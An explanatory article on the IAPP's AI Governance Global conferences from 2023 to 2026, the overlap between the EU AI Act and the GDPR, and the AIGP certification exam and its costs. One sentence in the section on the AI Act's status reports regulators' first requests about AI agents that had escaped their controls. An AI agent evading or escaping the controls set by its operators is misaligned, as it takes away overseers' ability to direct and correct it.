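# IAPP AI Governance Global: the conference series for AI governance professionals

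## Why did a privacy association start a conference on AI governance?

AI Governance Global is a series of professional conferences about how organisations control the artificial intelligence they build, buy and use. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who handle data protection, runs it. The first conference was in Boston in autumn 2023, and later ones have been in Brussels, Dublin, Boston again and Seattle.

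The IAPP was founded in 2000 and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. It is a not-for-profit that calls itself "policy neutral", meaning that it helps people apply privacy law but does not campaign for or against particular laws. It had 80,000 members in May 2023, when it moved into AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023). It now counts more than 100,000 professionals and has members in 155 countries. It runs conferences and sells courses and exams, and its older certificates cover privacy law, privacy technology and managing a privacy programme.

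Privacy professionals work out what personal data an organisation holds, whether the law allows the planned use of it, and what to do when something goes wrong. Many are lawyers. In a large company they usually report to a chief privacy officer. They do much of their work through privacy impact assessments, which are structured reviews of how a new product or business plan would affect the company's data and the people it describes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a version called the data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people at high risk.

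### What AI governance means inside a company

The IAPP's glossary, *Key Terms for AI Governance*, defines AI governance broadly to include laws, policies and processes at every level, from the international to the single organisation. At the conferences, the term mostly refers only to the policies, roles, assessments and controls an organisation uses to manage the risks of its AI.

Suppose a retailer's human resources department wants to buy a tool that scores job applications. In the kind of programme that Castic and Ruehr's *Takeaways from the IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* describes, the request goes to a committee that draws on several departments, sets the company's tolerance for risk and reviews proposed uses of AI. Human resources, legal, security, procurement, data science and privacy staff would all have a claim to a seat on it.

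Privacy officers already know some of the work of checking an AI recruitment tool. The first question for recruiters in *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment* (2024), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, is "Have you completed a DPIA?" (a data protection impact assessment). Other checks are further from a privacy officer's training. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, guidance from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists a bias audit and performance testing alongside the impact assessments. It advises employers to repeat many of the checks at several stages, from before they buy the tool until it is in live use. The audit checks whether the tool rejects one group more often than another, and performance testing checks whether its scores reflect candidates' ability to do the job.

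The retailer cannot leave all this to the vendor. In the United States, employers are responsible for discriminatory outcomes even when they use someone else's tool, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI in Hiring*. The law firm advises them to obtain validation studies, analyses of adverse impact and audit documents. The committee would also want to know who reviews the scores before anyone receives a rejection. According to *Algorithmic Bosses*, the IAPP's slides from the 2026 conference, that person must understand the output, weigh it against other information and have real power to overrule it.

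Who signs off differs from firm to firm. One workable arrangement is for the committee to judge whether the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance, and for the head of human resources, as the tool's owner, to accept that risk in writing. Someone then has to keep monitoring the tool, because its behaviour can change. In *Credo AI's Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference*, Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck (2023) explain that a hiring algorithm may look unbiased by itself, then start to take in performance reviews that mark down behaviour more common in one group, and in time penalise applicants from that group. Their employer, Credo AI, sells software for this sort of monitoring, but the mechanism they describe is real.

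### From the April summit to the AI Governance Center

The IAPP had covered AI before 2023. In *GPS 2023*, Moens and Selby recall that the association's 2019 summit for Australia and New Zealand included a panel on using privacy impact assessments to deal with AI risks. The situation changed when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022 and privacy regulators reacted soon after.

The IAPP held its Global Privacy Summit in Washington in the first week of April 2023. The lawyer Katz (2023) wrote in *Reporting from the IAPP Global Privacy Summit* that generative AI was "taking center stage", and Nina Schick said in her keynote that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days. The week before, Italy's data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT while it investigated how OpenAI collected data about Italians, and during the summit Canada's privacy commissioner opened a separate investigation. So privacy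 regulators, using privacy law, were the first officials to act against the best-known AI product, and the IAPP's members were the people in companies who knew how to deal with those regulators.

Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, added to the pressure when he said in a keynote, "There is no AI carveout," according to LaCasse's IAPP article *What's next for potential global AI regulation, best practices*. American law on discrimination in jobs, lending and housing already applied to automated decisions, as did the law on deceptive claims. A company that accepted this could not wait for an AI statute before putting someone in charge of AI governance.

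By then, the IAPP was already trying out AI governance training. A law firm's notice from February, Privacy World's *SPB's Julia Jacobson and Kyle Fath to Speak at IAPP's Global Privacy* (2023), advertised the association's "first ever" AI governance certificate training, to be held at the summit. This was apparently the all-day AI governance workshop that LaCasse describes.

Five weeks later, on 10 May, the IAPP (2023) launched the AI Governance Center, a unit within the association. Together with the centre, the IAPP announced a weekly newsletter, an annual conference that would start in Boston in November, and a new training course and certificate. The certificate became the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). In a letter to members, the IAPP said that its board had approved the centre unanimously and that "many of you are already doing the work".

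J. Trevor Hughes, the association's president, told Bloomberg Law that there were plenty of frameworks and principles for AI but fewer "tools and structures inside organizations" to put them into effect, a gap the association meant to fill.

### The case for privacy staff, and the survey behind it

The IAPP argued that privacy professionals had skills they could apply to AI governance. The best example is the impact assessment. Bloomberg Law explained that an assessment used to examine how a product launch would affect personal data could also be used to examine how an AI system would affect its users or society, for instance whether automated lending decisions would perpetuate discrimination. The steps are much the same: describing the use, identifying who could be harmed, choosing safeguards and keeping a record.

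In Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance*, Hughes acknowledged that some of the work falls outside the traditional domain of privacy staff, listing algorithmic bias, fairness, testing for discrimination, content moderation and intellectual property. In the retailer's case, that includes the bias audit and probably the performance testing. The full argument was that privacy staff knew the procedure but would have to learn much of the substance, which the IAPP would teach them. The IAPP has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it sells training, though the conclusion may still be right.

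As evidence, the IAPP cited its study with the consultancy FTI, the *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023), which came out in January, four months before the launch. Among respondents designing an approach to AI governance, more than 50% were building it on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

The researchers interviewed people at organisations in six industries (technology, life sciences, telecommunications, banking, staffing and retail) in North America, Europe and Asia. They also gathered data from 120 "privacy thought leaders" in workshops and live polls at an IAPP leadership retreat in July 2022. That group included some data scientists, AI engineers and product managers as well as privacy chiefs and lawyers, but all were attending a privacy association's retreat. A company whose engineers had built their own controls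 without talking to the privacy department was therefore unlikely to be represented. The 50% figure also leaves out companies that were not designing any AI governance, and the polling took place about four months before ChatGPT came out.

So the figures are fair evidence that reuse was common among organisations with a working privacy programme and an interest in the subject. They cannot show how common it was across business generally, or whether it helped. Hughes also overstated them slightly by telling Tech Brew that in more than half of cases the AI file "was already landing on…the privacy leader's desk". The figures covered organisations that built on the privacy department's procedures, which does not mean they put its head in charge of AI.

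Other people in privacy circles also reported that some companies were doing this. JD Supra's *Things We Learned at the 2023 IAPP*, a set of notes on the April summit, said companies were asking chief privacy officers to lead on AI governance. The association's managing director for Canada came away from its July retreat on AI with the same impression, according to a piece the IAPP (2023) published that month. Regulators later gave the argument some support. Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at Ireland's data protection authority, said in 2025 that GDPR impact assessments apply to AI, according to the IAPP's *Companies work to navigate operational, legal challenges associated with AI in HR*.

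The IAPP also had figures on the shortage of qualified people. In its *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, 33% of respondents named a lack of professional training and certification as a key challenge, and 31% named a complete lack of qualified staff. These figures are hard to interpret because people who answer a privacy association's survey may well have certification in mind already.

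### Advisers, supporters and a director

The centre's advisory board had 17 members. Five were company privacy chiefs: Julie Brill of Microsoft, Keith Enright of Google, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and their counterparts at eBay and the sports merchandiser Fanatics. Naomi Lefkovitz came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Denise Wong from Singapore's media and technology regulator. Three were academics, from Oxford, Brown and Ohio State, and most of the rest were lawyers, consultants or compliance people. Tech Brew reported that the board's job was to comment on the training and certificates and to connect the IAPP with people it should know.

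On 2 October the association opened its online AIGP training and published a list of "foundational supporters", organisations that had promised to train staff in AI governance. The IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023) names them and reports a total pledge of more than 1,000 employees, an average of a little over twenty each. The list includes Google, Microsoft, IBM, Pfizer, Vodafone, Walgreens and many law firms. All 45 are companies or professional firms, although the announcement described the group as ranging from Fortune 500 companies to government agencies. Some, such as Credo AI and Transcend, sell AI governance products, so the people in training were potential customers.

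According to the same announcement, 60% of organisations had an AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year, while 20% had a designated AI governance professional. Hughes called this a "workforce gap". Part of the gap is only a difference in timing, because the 60% includes planned functions, while the 20% includes only organisations with someone already in post.

Ten days later, less than three weeks before the Boston conference, the IAPP (2023) appointed Ashley Casovan as the centre's first managing director. Casovan's background was in data and AI policy more than in privacy. As director of data and digital for the government of Canada, Casovan had led work on what the IAPP calls the first national government policy for responsible AI. Casovan then ran the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit.

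### Boston, 31 October to 3 November 2023

The notice in The Boston Calendar included the question of who was "minding the store" while everyone talked about AI and spent billions on it. The conference sold out. Marathe (2023), in *In Case You Missed It*, wrote that it "maxed out at 1,200 attendees", many of them lawyers, technologists and government advisers on technology policy. The main sessions took place on 2 and 3 November at the Omni hotel in the city's Seaport district. Attendees' accounts, including Transcend's *The future of AI governance* (2023), name Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, among the headline speakers.

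In May, the IAPP had chosen the month for the conference, and the timing turned out to be lucky. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. The same day the G7 countries published guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. On 1 and 2 November governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Speakers in Boston were interpreting some of these documents within days of their release, and the panel that included Transcend's president opened with the executive order.

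Much of the programme started from privacy. On 2 November Dennis Hirsch, the Ohio State law professor on the advisory board, chaired a session on how companies were adapting their privacy procedures. The association later put it online as *Leveraging privacy procedures to tackle AI governance challenges* (2023). That afternoon's panel, "Can Generative AI Survive the GDPR?", had speakers from Google and from France's data protection authority. The organisers' notice for the panel, *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 1/2* (2023), explains that the GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and that companies training language models on such data cannot realistically ask everyone for consent. The panel was to consider whether they could instead rely on "legitimate interest", a basis that does not require consent.

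The next day Brill, Enright and Montgomery took the stage with Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, to explain how their companies approached AI governance. The podcast SHIFT recorded the session and released it as *Live* (2023). Three of the four sat on the centre's advisory board, and their three employers were foundational supporters.

Advocates spoke that afternoon in an hour-long session called "Civil Society and Academia: What We're Missing". According to the session description in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* (2023), many of the ideas that governance staff now put into practice, such as defining harms, reducing bias and demanding explanations, came from the advocacy community. Ridhi Shetty of the Center and Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance spoke alongside two academics from the advisory board, Brent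 Mittelstadt and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The session included housing as an example that people working on AI could learn from.

One panel covered technical AI safety. Cornelia Kutterer, another adviser to the centre, organised a discussion of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to act in line with human values, "viewed through the lens of European law". The listed speakers were Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who researches alignment at MIT, the philosopher Philippe Verreault-Julien, and Leonardo Cervera-Navas of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to the notice, *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 2/2* (2023), they were to discuss how safety research could enter AI governance, and how the EU AI Act, then still a draft, dealt with foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products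 run. The subject was unusual for an audience of compliance staff, and attendees hardly mentioned it in what they wrote afterwards.

The fullest account of the sessions is by Castic and Ruehr, two privacy lawyers at Hintze Law, and it gives practical advice. Their main advice was to start with the processes and rules a company already has. Firms that had a process for checking vendors had added AI questions to it, and rules for classifying data had helped them decide what staff could paste into an outside chatbot. Castic and Ruehr also suggested NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that had come up often in the sessions, and told companies to adapt it to their own business. They thought banning AI was a poor strategy, because passing up real gains in efficiency might be the bigger risk.

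They also warned that regulators agreed companies should assess AI risks but had no consensus on how. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered "disgorgement" in some settlements, which requires a company to give up data and the models it trained on that data. This could hurt a firm whose product relied on such a model far more than a fine. Funding was also short, particularly where management saw AI governance purely as compliance, though some teams had done better by showing business units what a programme would let them do.

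Castic and Ruehr told privacy professionals, "You know how to do this," but also reported that privacy teams were "not necessarily owning AI governance". At many companies business managers had stepped up to own or share it, especially where AI was important to the products. Companies were using the privacy department's methods but often giving the responsibility to somebody else. This is one account by two attendees, but they had no reason to play down the role of privacy staff, and their account fits the survey better than Hughes's remark about the privacy leader's desk does.

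Gamboa and colleagues argued that the privacy department might not be enough because privacy rules mostly apply across an organisation, whereas AI needs requirements for each system and each use. They gave the example of a face-recognition model, which is fairly harmless when it unlocks a phone but a serious threat to civil liberties when the police use it for surveillance.

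## What have the conferences since 2024 been about?

AI Governance Global has met six times, three times in Europe and three times in North America. The European meetings have followed the European Union's AI Act from its adoption in 2024 to the practical difficulties of complying with it. The North American meetings have had no single law to follow and have covered a wider range of topics. The dates below are for the main conference and exclude training and workshop days.

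| Date | City | Attendance | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 November 2023 | Boston | 1,200 (sold out) | Jacinda Ardern, Julie Brill, Keith Enright, Christina Montgomery |
| June 2024 (closing session 5 June) | Brussels | over 600 | Brad Smith, Matt Brittin, Shannon Vallor, Dragoş Tudorache, Nick Clegg, Alexandra Reeve Givens |
| 14–15 May 2025 | Dublin | nearly 700 | Michael McGrath, Niamh Smyth, Emma Redmond, Ronan Davy, Helen Dixon, Daniel Susskind |
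| 18–19 September 2025 | Boston | not known | Kate Darling, Amy Kurzweil, Chris Miller, Suresh Venkatasubramanian |
| 3–4 June 2026 | Dublin | "hundreds" (advance billing: more than 700) | Lucilla Sioli, Michael McNamara, Andrew Strait, Mark Little |
| 8–9 October 2026 | Seattle, jointly with Privacy. Security. Risk. | "hundreds" | Nick Brown, Andrew Yang, Christof Koch, Jasmine Sun |

The IAPP apparently held no North American edition in 2024. After the Brussels edition, it advertised three more conferences for that year, in Los Angeles, Brussels and Melbourne, all about privacy or data protection. The IAPP later wrote that AI Governance Global "returned to Boston in 2025".

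### Brussels, June 2024

The EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, about two weeks before the Brussels conference. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, have separate duties.

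According to the IAPP's recap, much of the discussion was about whether the Act could become the standard for AI that the GDPR had become for privacy. Three of the six keynote speakers came from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, was the only academic.

Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, thought people were celebrating too early. In the closing session he told Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, that AI policy could fragment unless governments agreed on some common approach. He said regulators tended to treat passing a law as a success in itself, when what mattered was whether its content suited the technology and whether it could work "evenly across the world". The IAPP's report of the conversation quotes only Clegg.

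Tudorache, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, spoke in the same session, according to IAPP's *Dragoș Tudorache on the passage of the EU AI Act* (2024). He said the rules gave industry a sense of direction without hampering innovation, and that regulators and companies now shared a responsibility to make the model work and "prove to everyone" that it was the right one.

That was only a partial answer to Clegg. If the Act worked well, other governments might copy it, as many had copied the GDPR, and the rules would converge. In the meantime, a company that sells in fifty countries would still have to deal with the differences between their rules. Clegg's employer, Meta, is such a company, so his test of even application suited it. A law can also serve Europeans well even if no other government adopts it.

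Other delegates were more hopeful about common rules. They saw the Act, the G7's guiding principles and a United Nations resolution on AI as the beginnings of a global "regulatory floor". But they noted that some countries approach AI governance as a matter of ethics and human rights and others as a matter of economics. The rules above that floor will therefore probably keep differing.

Brittin, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, was less worried about the rules. He said Google supported regulation but would not wait for it, and that the greatest risk was "missing the moment". He recalled an Italian regulator who had compared technology to a fork, which people can use to eat spaghetti or to stab someone in the hand. "We don't ban forks, but we have consequences for their misuse," Brittin said. The AI Act goes further by putting duties on the maker before any misuse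 occurs, if the use is high-risk.

### Dublin, May 2025

By the following May the Act's first bans applied, and most of the advice was about compliance. Forvis Mazars, an accountancy and consulting firm that hosted a reception during the conference, put attendance at nearly 700 in its *Key takeaways from IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2025*. IAPP's *Keynote speakers* includes McGrath, the European commissioner for justice and consumer protection, and Dixon, who had been Ireland's data protection commissioner for almost a decade.

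Smyth, the Irish minister responsible for AI, opened the conference. She said that AI governance "is not an obstacle to AI development", because AI will not spread widely unless the public trusts it. Ireland intended to apply the Act in full and was considering a central authority to supervise it. Roccia (2025), the IAPP's managing director for Europe, described the speech in *A view from Brussels* and also noticed that people were talking less about existential risks and more about nearer ones, such as job displacement.

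One keynote panel discussed where a company should start. The panellists were Redmond of OpenAI and Davy of Anthropic, both in-house lawyers, and a speaker from Akara, an Irish company that makes hospital robots. Roccia reported that they advised companies to identify the problem AI would solve, involve several departments, and choose a structure that suits their size, sector and risks, since no best model existed yet. Attendees had heard much the same advice in Boston in 2023.

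The AI Act was causing difficulties because there was little guidance on practical points and companies faced many different authorities. People found it very helpful, though, that the Act's duties take effect in stages.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the Act was among those already in effect. It requires companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but no regulator had defined what is enough. A commissioner from Ireland's data protection authority suggested adding AI to companies' existing training on cybersecurity and the GDPR.

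Forvis Mazars reported several more suggestions of this sort, some of them from regulators. Organisations could keep track of their AI systems in the record of personal data use that the GDPR already requires. To monitor a system after its launch, which speakers found hard, they could adapt existing logs, access controls and software that stops confidential data from leaving the company. Many employees had started using outside chatbots before there were any rules. Speakers repeatedly said it was too late to stop this, so companies should offer approved tools good enough for employees to prefer them.

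This is the IAPP's original argument for reusing privacy procedures, and it is sensible for a small firm that cannot afford a separate set for AI. But a record of personal data will not include a system that uses none, such as one that predicts when a machine will break down.

### Dublin, June 2026

The conference returned to the same building a year later. The European Commission's advance notice, *IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2026*, said more than 700 professionals would attend, but the IAPP afterwards wrote only of "hundreds".

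More of the speakers now came from public bodies. Sioli directs the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. McNamara is an Irish member of the European Parliament. Strait is head of societal resilience at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He was on a panel with Ireland's online safety commissioner, a fellow from Oxford and a strategist from the data company ZoomInfo. The IAPP's agenda listed their subject as practical ways to anticipate policy shifts.

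Ireland was about to take over the presidency of the Council of the EU, the body in which member states negotiate laws. Jean Carberry of the Irish enterprise department joined a panel on the AI projects that the presidency and the Commission would lead together, according to RegHorizon (2026), which had its own speaker at the conference. RegHorizon thought the focus was shifting from writing AI principles to applying them.

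France, which held the 2026 presidency of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, officially acknowledged the conference as contributing to its priorities. The IAPP calls the event "G7-labeled" and thinks this put it "at the heart of global AI governance". RegHorizon also called it "an official G7 conference", which is too strong. The label is a government endorsement, but it did not make the conference a meeting of G7 governments or give its discussions any official force.

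### A session on two overlapping laws

An hour-long session on the last morning covered how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. In the session's description, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, the IAPP said it would analyze the main operational problems. In a guide from that April, the IAPP (2026) explained that the AI Act is a product safety law that includes some consideration of individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right.

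The retailer that wants a tool to score job applications is the "controller" under the GDPR, because it decides why and how to use the applicants' data. It therefore has most of the duties. It needs a lawful basis, probably an impact assessment, and normally a human involved in any decision as serious as a rejection.

Under the AI Act, recruitment is a high-risk use, and the vendor, or "provider", has the heaviest duties. Before selling the tool, the vendor must test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The retailer, or "deployer", has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the tool's logs and tell applicants about it.

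These duties meet in several places:

- **Impact assessments.** The AI Act tells deployers to use the vendor's documentation when they carry out the GDPR assessment, so a retailer with a poor vendor will struggle with both laws.
- **Bias testing.** To find out whether the tool rejects one ethnic group more often, the vendor needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to use. The AI Act makes a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems.
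- **Incidents.** A company normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority. A vendor reports a serious incident under the AI Act to a different authority, usually within 15 days.

IAPP's slides, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* (2026), end with a reading list of the association's own guides, including one on incident reporting and one on how the AI Act intersects with other laws. IAPP also offered a half-day workshop on the Act, *EU AI Act Comprehensive*, for an extra fee.

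The Commission and the board of European data protection authorities were still preparing official guidance on the overlap, according to CPDP's *Untangling the AI Act–GDPR Web*, the notice for a workshop at another conference two weeks earlier. The Dublin panel could therefore teach people where the two laws conflict, but it could only guess how regulators would resolve some of those conflicts.

### Where the AI Act stands now

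The law was also changing while the IAPP taught it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The main one for AI would postpone the duties on high-risk systems, because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. For uses such as hiring, the date would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would also widen the exception for bias testing and relieve companies of the literacy duty that speakers had discussed in 2025. Negotiations were still under way when the IAPP advertised the Dublin session.

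Some postponement has probably been adopted since then. On 2 December 2026, Casovan wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the deadline for high-risk systems "nears", although the original deadline for hiring tools had passed four months earlier. But Casovan may have meant the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices, which the Act had always set for August 2027.

Casovan found that the rules were starting to shape how companies design, deploy and govern AI. At the IAPP's Europe Congress in Brussels that November, detailed talks about technical standards had replaced general ones about the Act. One session covered what an assessor will ask to see under EN 18286, a new European standard for the quality management systems that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems.

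Enforcement has begun for the largest developers. Linford (2026), relying on a Euronews report, writes in *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first requests under the EU AI Act in October 2026. The requests reportedly concerned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that had escaped their controls.

### Boston, September 2025

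The United States had no comprehensive AI law, and even in Boston the IAPP listed the EU AI Act among the main things attendees learned about. The keynotes were broader. Darling, of the MIT Media Lab, studies how people relate to robots. Kurzweil is a cartoonist whose graphic memoir involves a chatbot made from her late grandfather's writings. Miller wrote a history of the struggle over computer chips, and Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, had also spoken in 2023.

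EDPO's *IAPP AI Governance Global North America 2025* has a useful list of session topics. EDPO represents foreign companies in the EU under the GDPR, so it had a professional interest in comparing laws. It praised a session that compared the EU AI Act with an American executive order and China's interim measures, showing where their definitions matched and where they left gaps. By then, people evidently needed such a guide because of the fragmentation Clegg had discussed.

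Companies in many countries were adopting AI impact assessments unevenly, often as part of their existing risk management. They had trouble measuring whether the assessments were effective and getting full information from their AI suppliers. The lack of supplier information matters a great deal to a firm like the retailer, because it cannot assess a tool that its vendor will not describe.

EDPO also heard that an AI system's behaviour can be explained in two ways. A global explanation describes how the model works overall, which helps regulators and operations teams. A local explanation covers a single result, which is what a doctor or compliance officer reviewing that result needs. Another discussion compared the United States with China. In that comparison, China's government made decisions quickly, while the United States was creative but was running into limits on energy and infrastructure.

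Disputes over copyright were growing, especially over whether developers may train models on protected work. EDPO thought the session on copyright was excellent but did not report what people said, because the organisers had applied the Chatham House Rule. The rule normally lets listeners repeat what they heard without naming the speaker.

American state laws were a theme the next month at the IAPP's other autumn conference, Privacy. Security. Risk. (P.S.R.), an older event about privacy and technology. EDPO's *IAPP PSR 2025 SAN DIEGO* (2025) lists the Colorado AI Act, updates to California's privacy law and the EU AI Act as the rules that would define the next two years. The notes also give AI governance a leading place, so the two conferences' programmes were already overlapping.

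### Seattle, October 2026

The IAPP then combined P.S.R. and AI Governance Global. By December 2025, its *Save the Dates* listed them as one event in Seattle in October 2026. The IAPP said the purpose was to bring together experts in privacy, technology, AI and cybersecurity law "to show you where they connect".

Brown, the attorney general of Washington state, talked mostly about privacy in an on-stage interview with Mike Hintze, a privacy lawyer. He said the state was "behind where we should be" because it had no comprehensive privacy law, only laws for particular areas. A broad bill had come close to passing several years earlier but failed when technology companies, privacy advocates and others could not agree.

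Hintze asked why there had been so little public enforcement of the My Health My Data Act, Washington's 2023 law on health information. The law lets individuals sue, and businesses had expected far more cases than were filed. Brown answered that the law was still fairly new and that his office preferred to solve problems without going to court, though more cases might follow. Bracy's account, *Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement*, contains almost nothing about AI.

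The other keynotes probably contained more. The IAPP had announced that Yang, the former presidential candidate, would speak about automation, the future of work and data privacy, and that Koch, a neuroscientist, would draw on his latest book about consciousness. Sun is an independent writer.

Four of the nine agenda chairs the IAPP named for Dublin in 2026 had "AI governance" in their job titles. None of the eleven for Seattle did, and most of them worked in privacy or as company lawyers. Job titles are weak evidence of what the sessions covered, but they suggest that a joint conference draws more on people from traditional privacy work.

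### The plans for 2027

In 2027 the IAPP will combine both the European and North American editions of AI Governance Global with other conferences. It plans to hold the European edition in London on 5–8 April with its UK Intensive, a data protection conference. It has announced the North American edition for Vancouver, again with P.S.R., which it had earlier scheduled for 14–17 September.

The announcements give dates and venues but no reason for combining the events. The most likely explanation is that AI has spread through everything else the association does. Its summits and congresses in Washington, Toronto, Brussels, Singapore and Sydney now all have the subtitle "Privacy | AI governance | Cybersecurity law". MLex (2026) noted that the 2026 Global Summit in Washington was the first to include a subject besides privacy in its title. *6 Key Takeaways From the IAPP 2026 Global Summit* (2026),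 by the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, adds that AI was no longer a standalone topic in the programme. Members interested in AI governance can now find it at any of these meetings, so they have less reason to travel to a separate one.

The attendance figures do not suggest that the series was failing. The European conference grew between 2024 and 2025, and the organisers expected at least as many people in 2026. The only firm figure for North America is 1,200 in 2023, which is not enough to show a trend. The IAPP lists P.S.R. alone for 2028 and 2029, but it also listed P.S.R. alone for 2027 before adding AI Governance Global to the title.

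## How is the conference tied to the IAPP's AI governance certificate?

The IAPP sells training for the AIGP certificate alongside AI Governance Global and has offered the exam there at a discount. It also counts hours spent in conference sessions towards the continuing education that holders need to keep the certificate. Candidates don't have to attend the conference to earn the certificate, because the exam is on sale all year and they can take it at a test centre or at home.

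### From a list of topics to an exam

The exam is based on the Body of Knowledge, a document that lists what a candidate must know. The IAPP released it in June 2023, about six weeks after launching the AI Governance Center, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Governance Professional* (2023). It had six main parts, and the IAPP planned to review it every six months. The certification team consulted people in privacy, law, ethics and computer science, and IBM staff commented on drafts. Doug Forman, the IAPP's certification director, said in an IAPP article that candidates should have "a degree of familiarity" with everything on the list.

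The training course followed in October. The IAPP usually takes about a year to build a course, but it built this one in 17 weeks, partly by having experts record video lessons at its headquarters. At first it did not print a book because the field was changing too quickly. The official textbook, the IAPP's *AI Governance*, is now available in print for $95.

The IAPP (2024) announced the exam on 5 March 2024, and the first candidates took it on 4 April at the association's Global Privacy Summit. Hughes said that over 4,000 people had already signed up for the training, but that figure doesn't show how many went on to pass the exam.

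### What the revisions changed

The Body of Knowledge had seven parts, or "domains", by the time of the first exam. In February 2025 the IAPP cut them to four. According to the IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, it dropped the history of AI, content it thought too technical, laws not yet adopted, and a domain on unresolved issues.

The same revision added several topics. Candidates now had to know which features of AI, such as its opacity and speed, call for a special approach to governance. They also had to know how the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users differ, and how to carry out or review an impact assessment of a model the company has chosen. The IAPP explained in its *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) that it wanted to test daily responsibilities more than theoretical questions. It left out American state laws on AI because they were "piecemeal" and could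 overwhelm the rest of the exam.

The version in force since 2 February 2026 changed less. According to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page, the part on the EU AI Act now also covers AI laws passed elsewhere. The new version refers to AI systems as well as models, and gives more examples.

The IAPP now reviews the document once a year. About 10% to 15% of the exam's content usually changes, with at least 90 days' notice, according to the IAPP's general candidate handbook (2025). The conferences can therefore cover new developments before the exam does. The Dublin speakers, for example, could discuss a proposed amendment to the AI Act months before it could appear in an exam question.

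### The exam

The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 count towards the result. Candidates have two hours and 45 minutes, plus an optional 15-minute break, after which they cannot return to the first half. Some questions require several answers, such as three out of five, and the IAPP's *Certification FAQs* says there is no partial credit. About 30% of the questions relate to case studies, according to the IAPP's 2024 AIGP handbook.

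| Domain | Scored questions | Examples of what a candidate should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | Define who is responsible for what; set policies for suppliers |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Place a system in the AI Act's risk classes; apply discrimination law to AI |
| Governing AI development | 21–25 | Check the right to use training data; plan tests for bias |
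| Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Review a vendor's contract; monitor a system and switch it off if necessary |

The ranges are from the 2025 blueprint. Training Camp, which sells AIGP courses, gives the same ranges for the current version in *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained* (2026).

In the 2025 blueprint, existing privacy law accounts for only four to six of the 85 scored questions, so a lawyer who knows the GDPR well could still fail. This fits Hughes's 2023 remark that much of the subject lies outside privacy work. Privacy staff will still find some of the methods familiar, because the blueprint covers impact assessments under both development and deployment.

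Exam scores run from 100 to 500, and the pass mark is 300. After trial testing, a board of experts decides how many correct answers are enough to pass, and the IAPP assigns that number a score of 300, so 300 does not mean 60% correct. The general handbook gives a hypothetical example in which a candidate needs 50 correct answers out of 75. The IAPP does not tell candidates how many they got right.

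The AIGP exam has no prerequisites. The IAPP does not appear to publish its pass rate or the number of AIGP holders. It reports only that more than 41,000 people hold any of its certificates, most of which are about privacy. Employers therefore cannot tell from public figures how selective the exam is.

### What a candidate would have paid and gained in Dublin

In Dublin in June 2026, someone with no IAPP certificate could take the AIGP class on the 1st and 2nd, attend the conference on the 3rd and 4th, and sit the exam after the conference closed. The IAPP advertised the class as a "head start on exam prep" and offered the exam at a reduced price.

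Four days in Dublin would not have been enough preparation for most beginners. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study, and the class was worth 13 credits, or about 13 hours at the usual rate of one credit an hour. Candidates also had to register for the exam by 18 May.

The exam costs $649 for IAPP members and $799 for others, according to the 2024 handbook, and Training Camp lists the same prices for 2026. Candidates who pass must then either join the IAPP for $295 a year or pay a $250 maintenance fee for the certificate's two-year term.

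| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | $649 | $799 |
| Membership or maintenance fee, at the start | $295 | $250 |
| **Total to become certified** | **$944** | **$1,049** |
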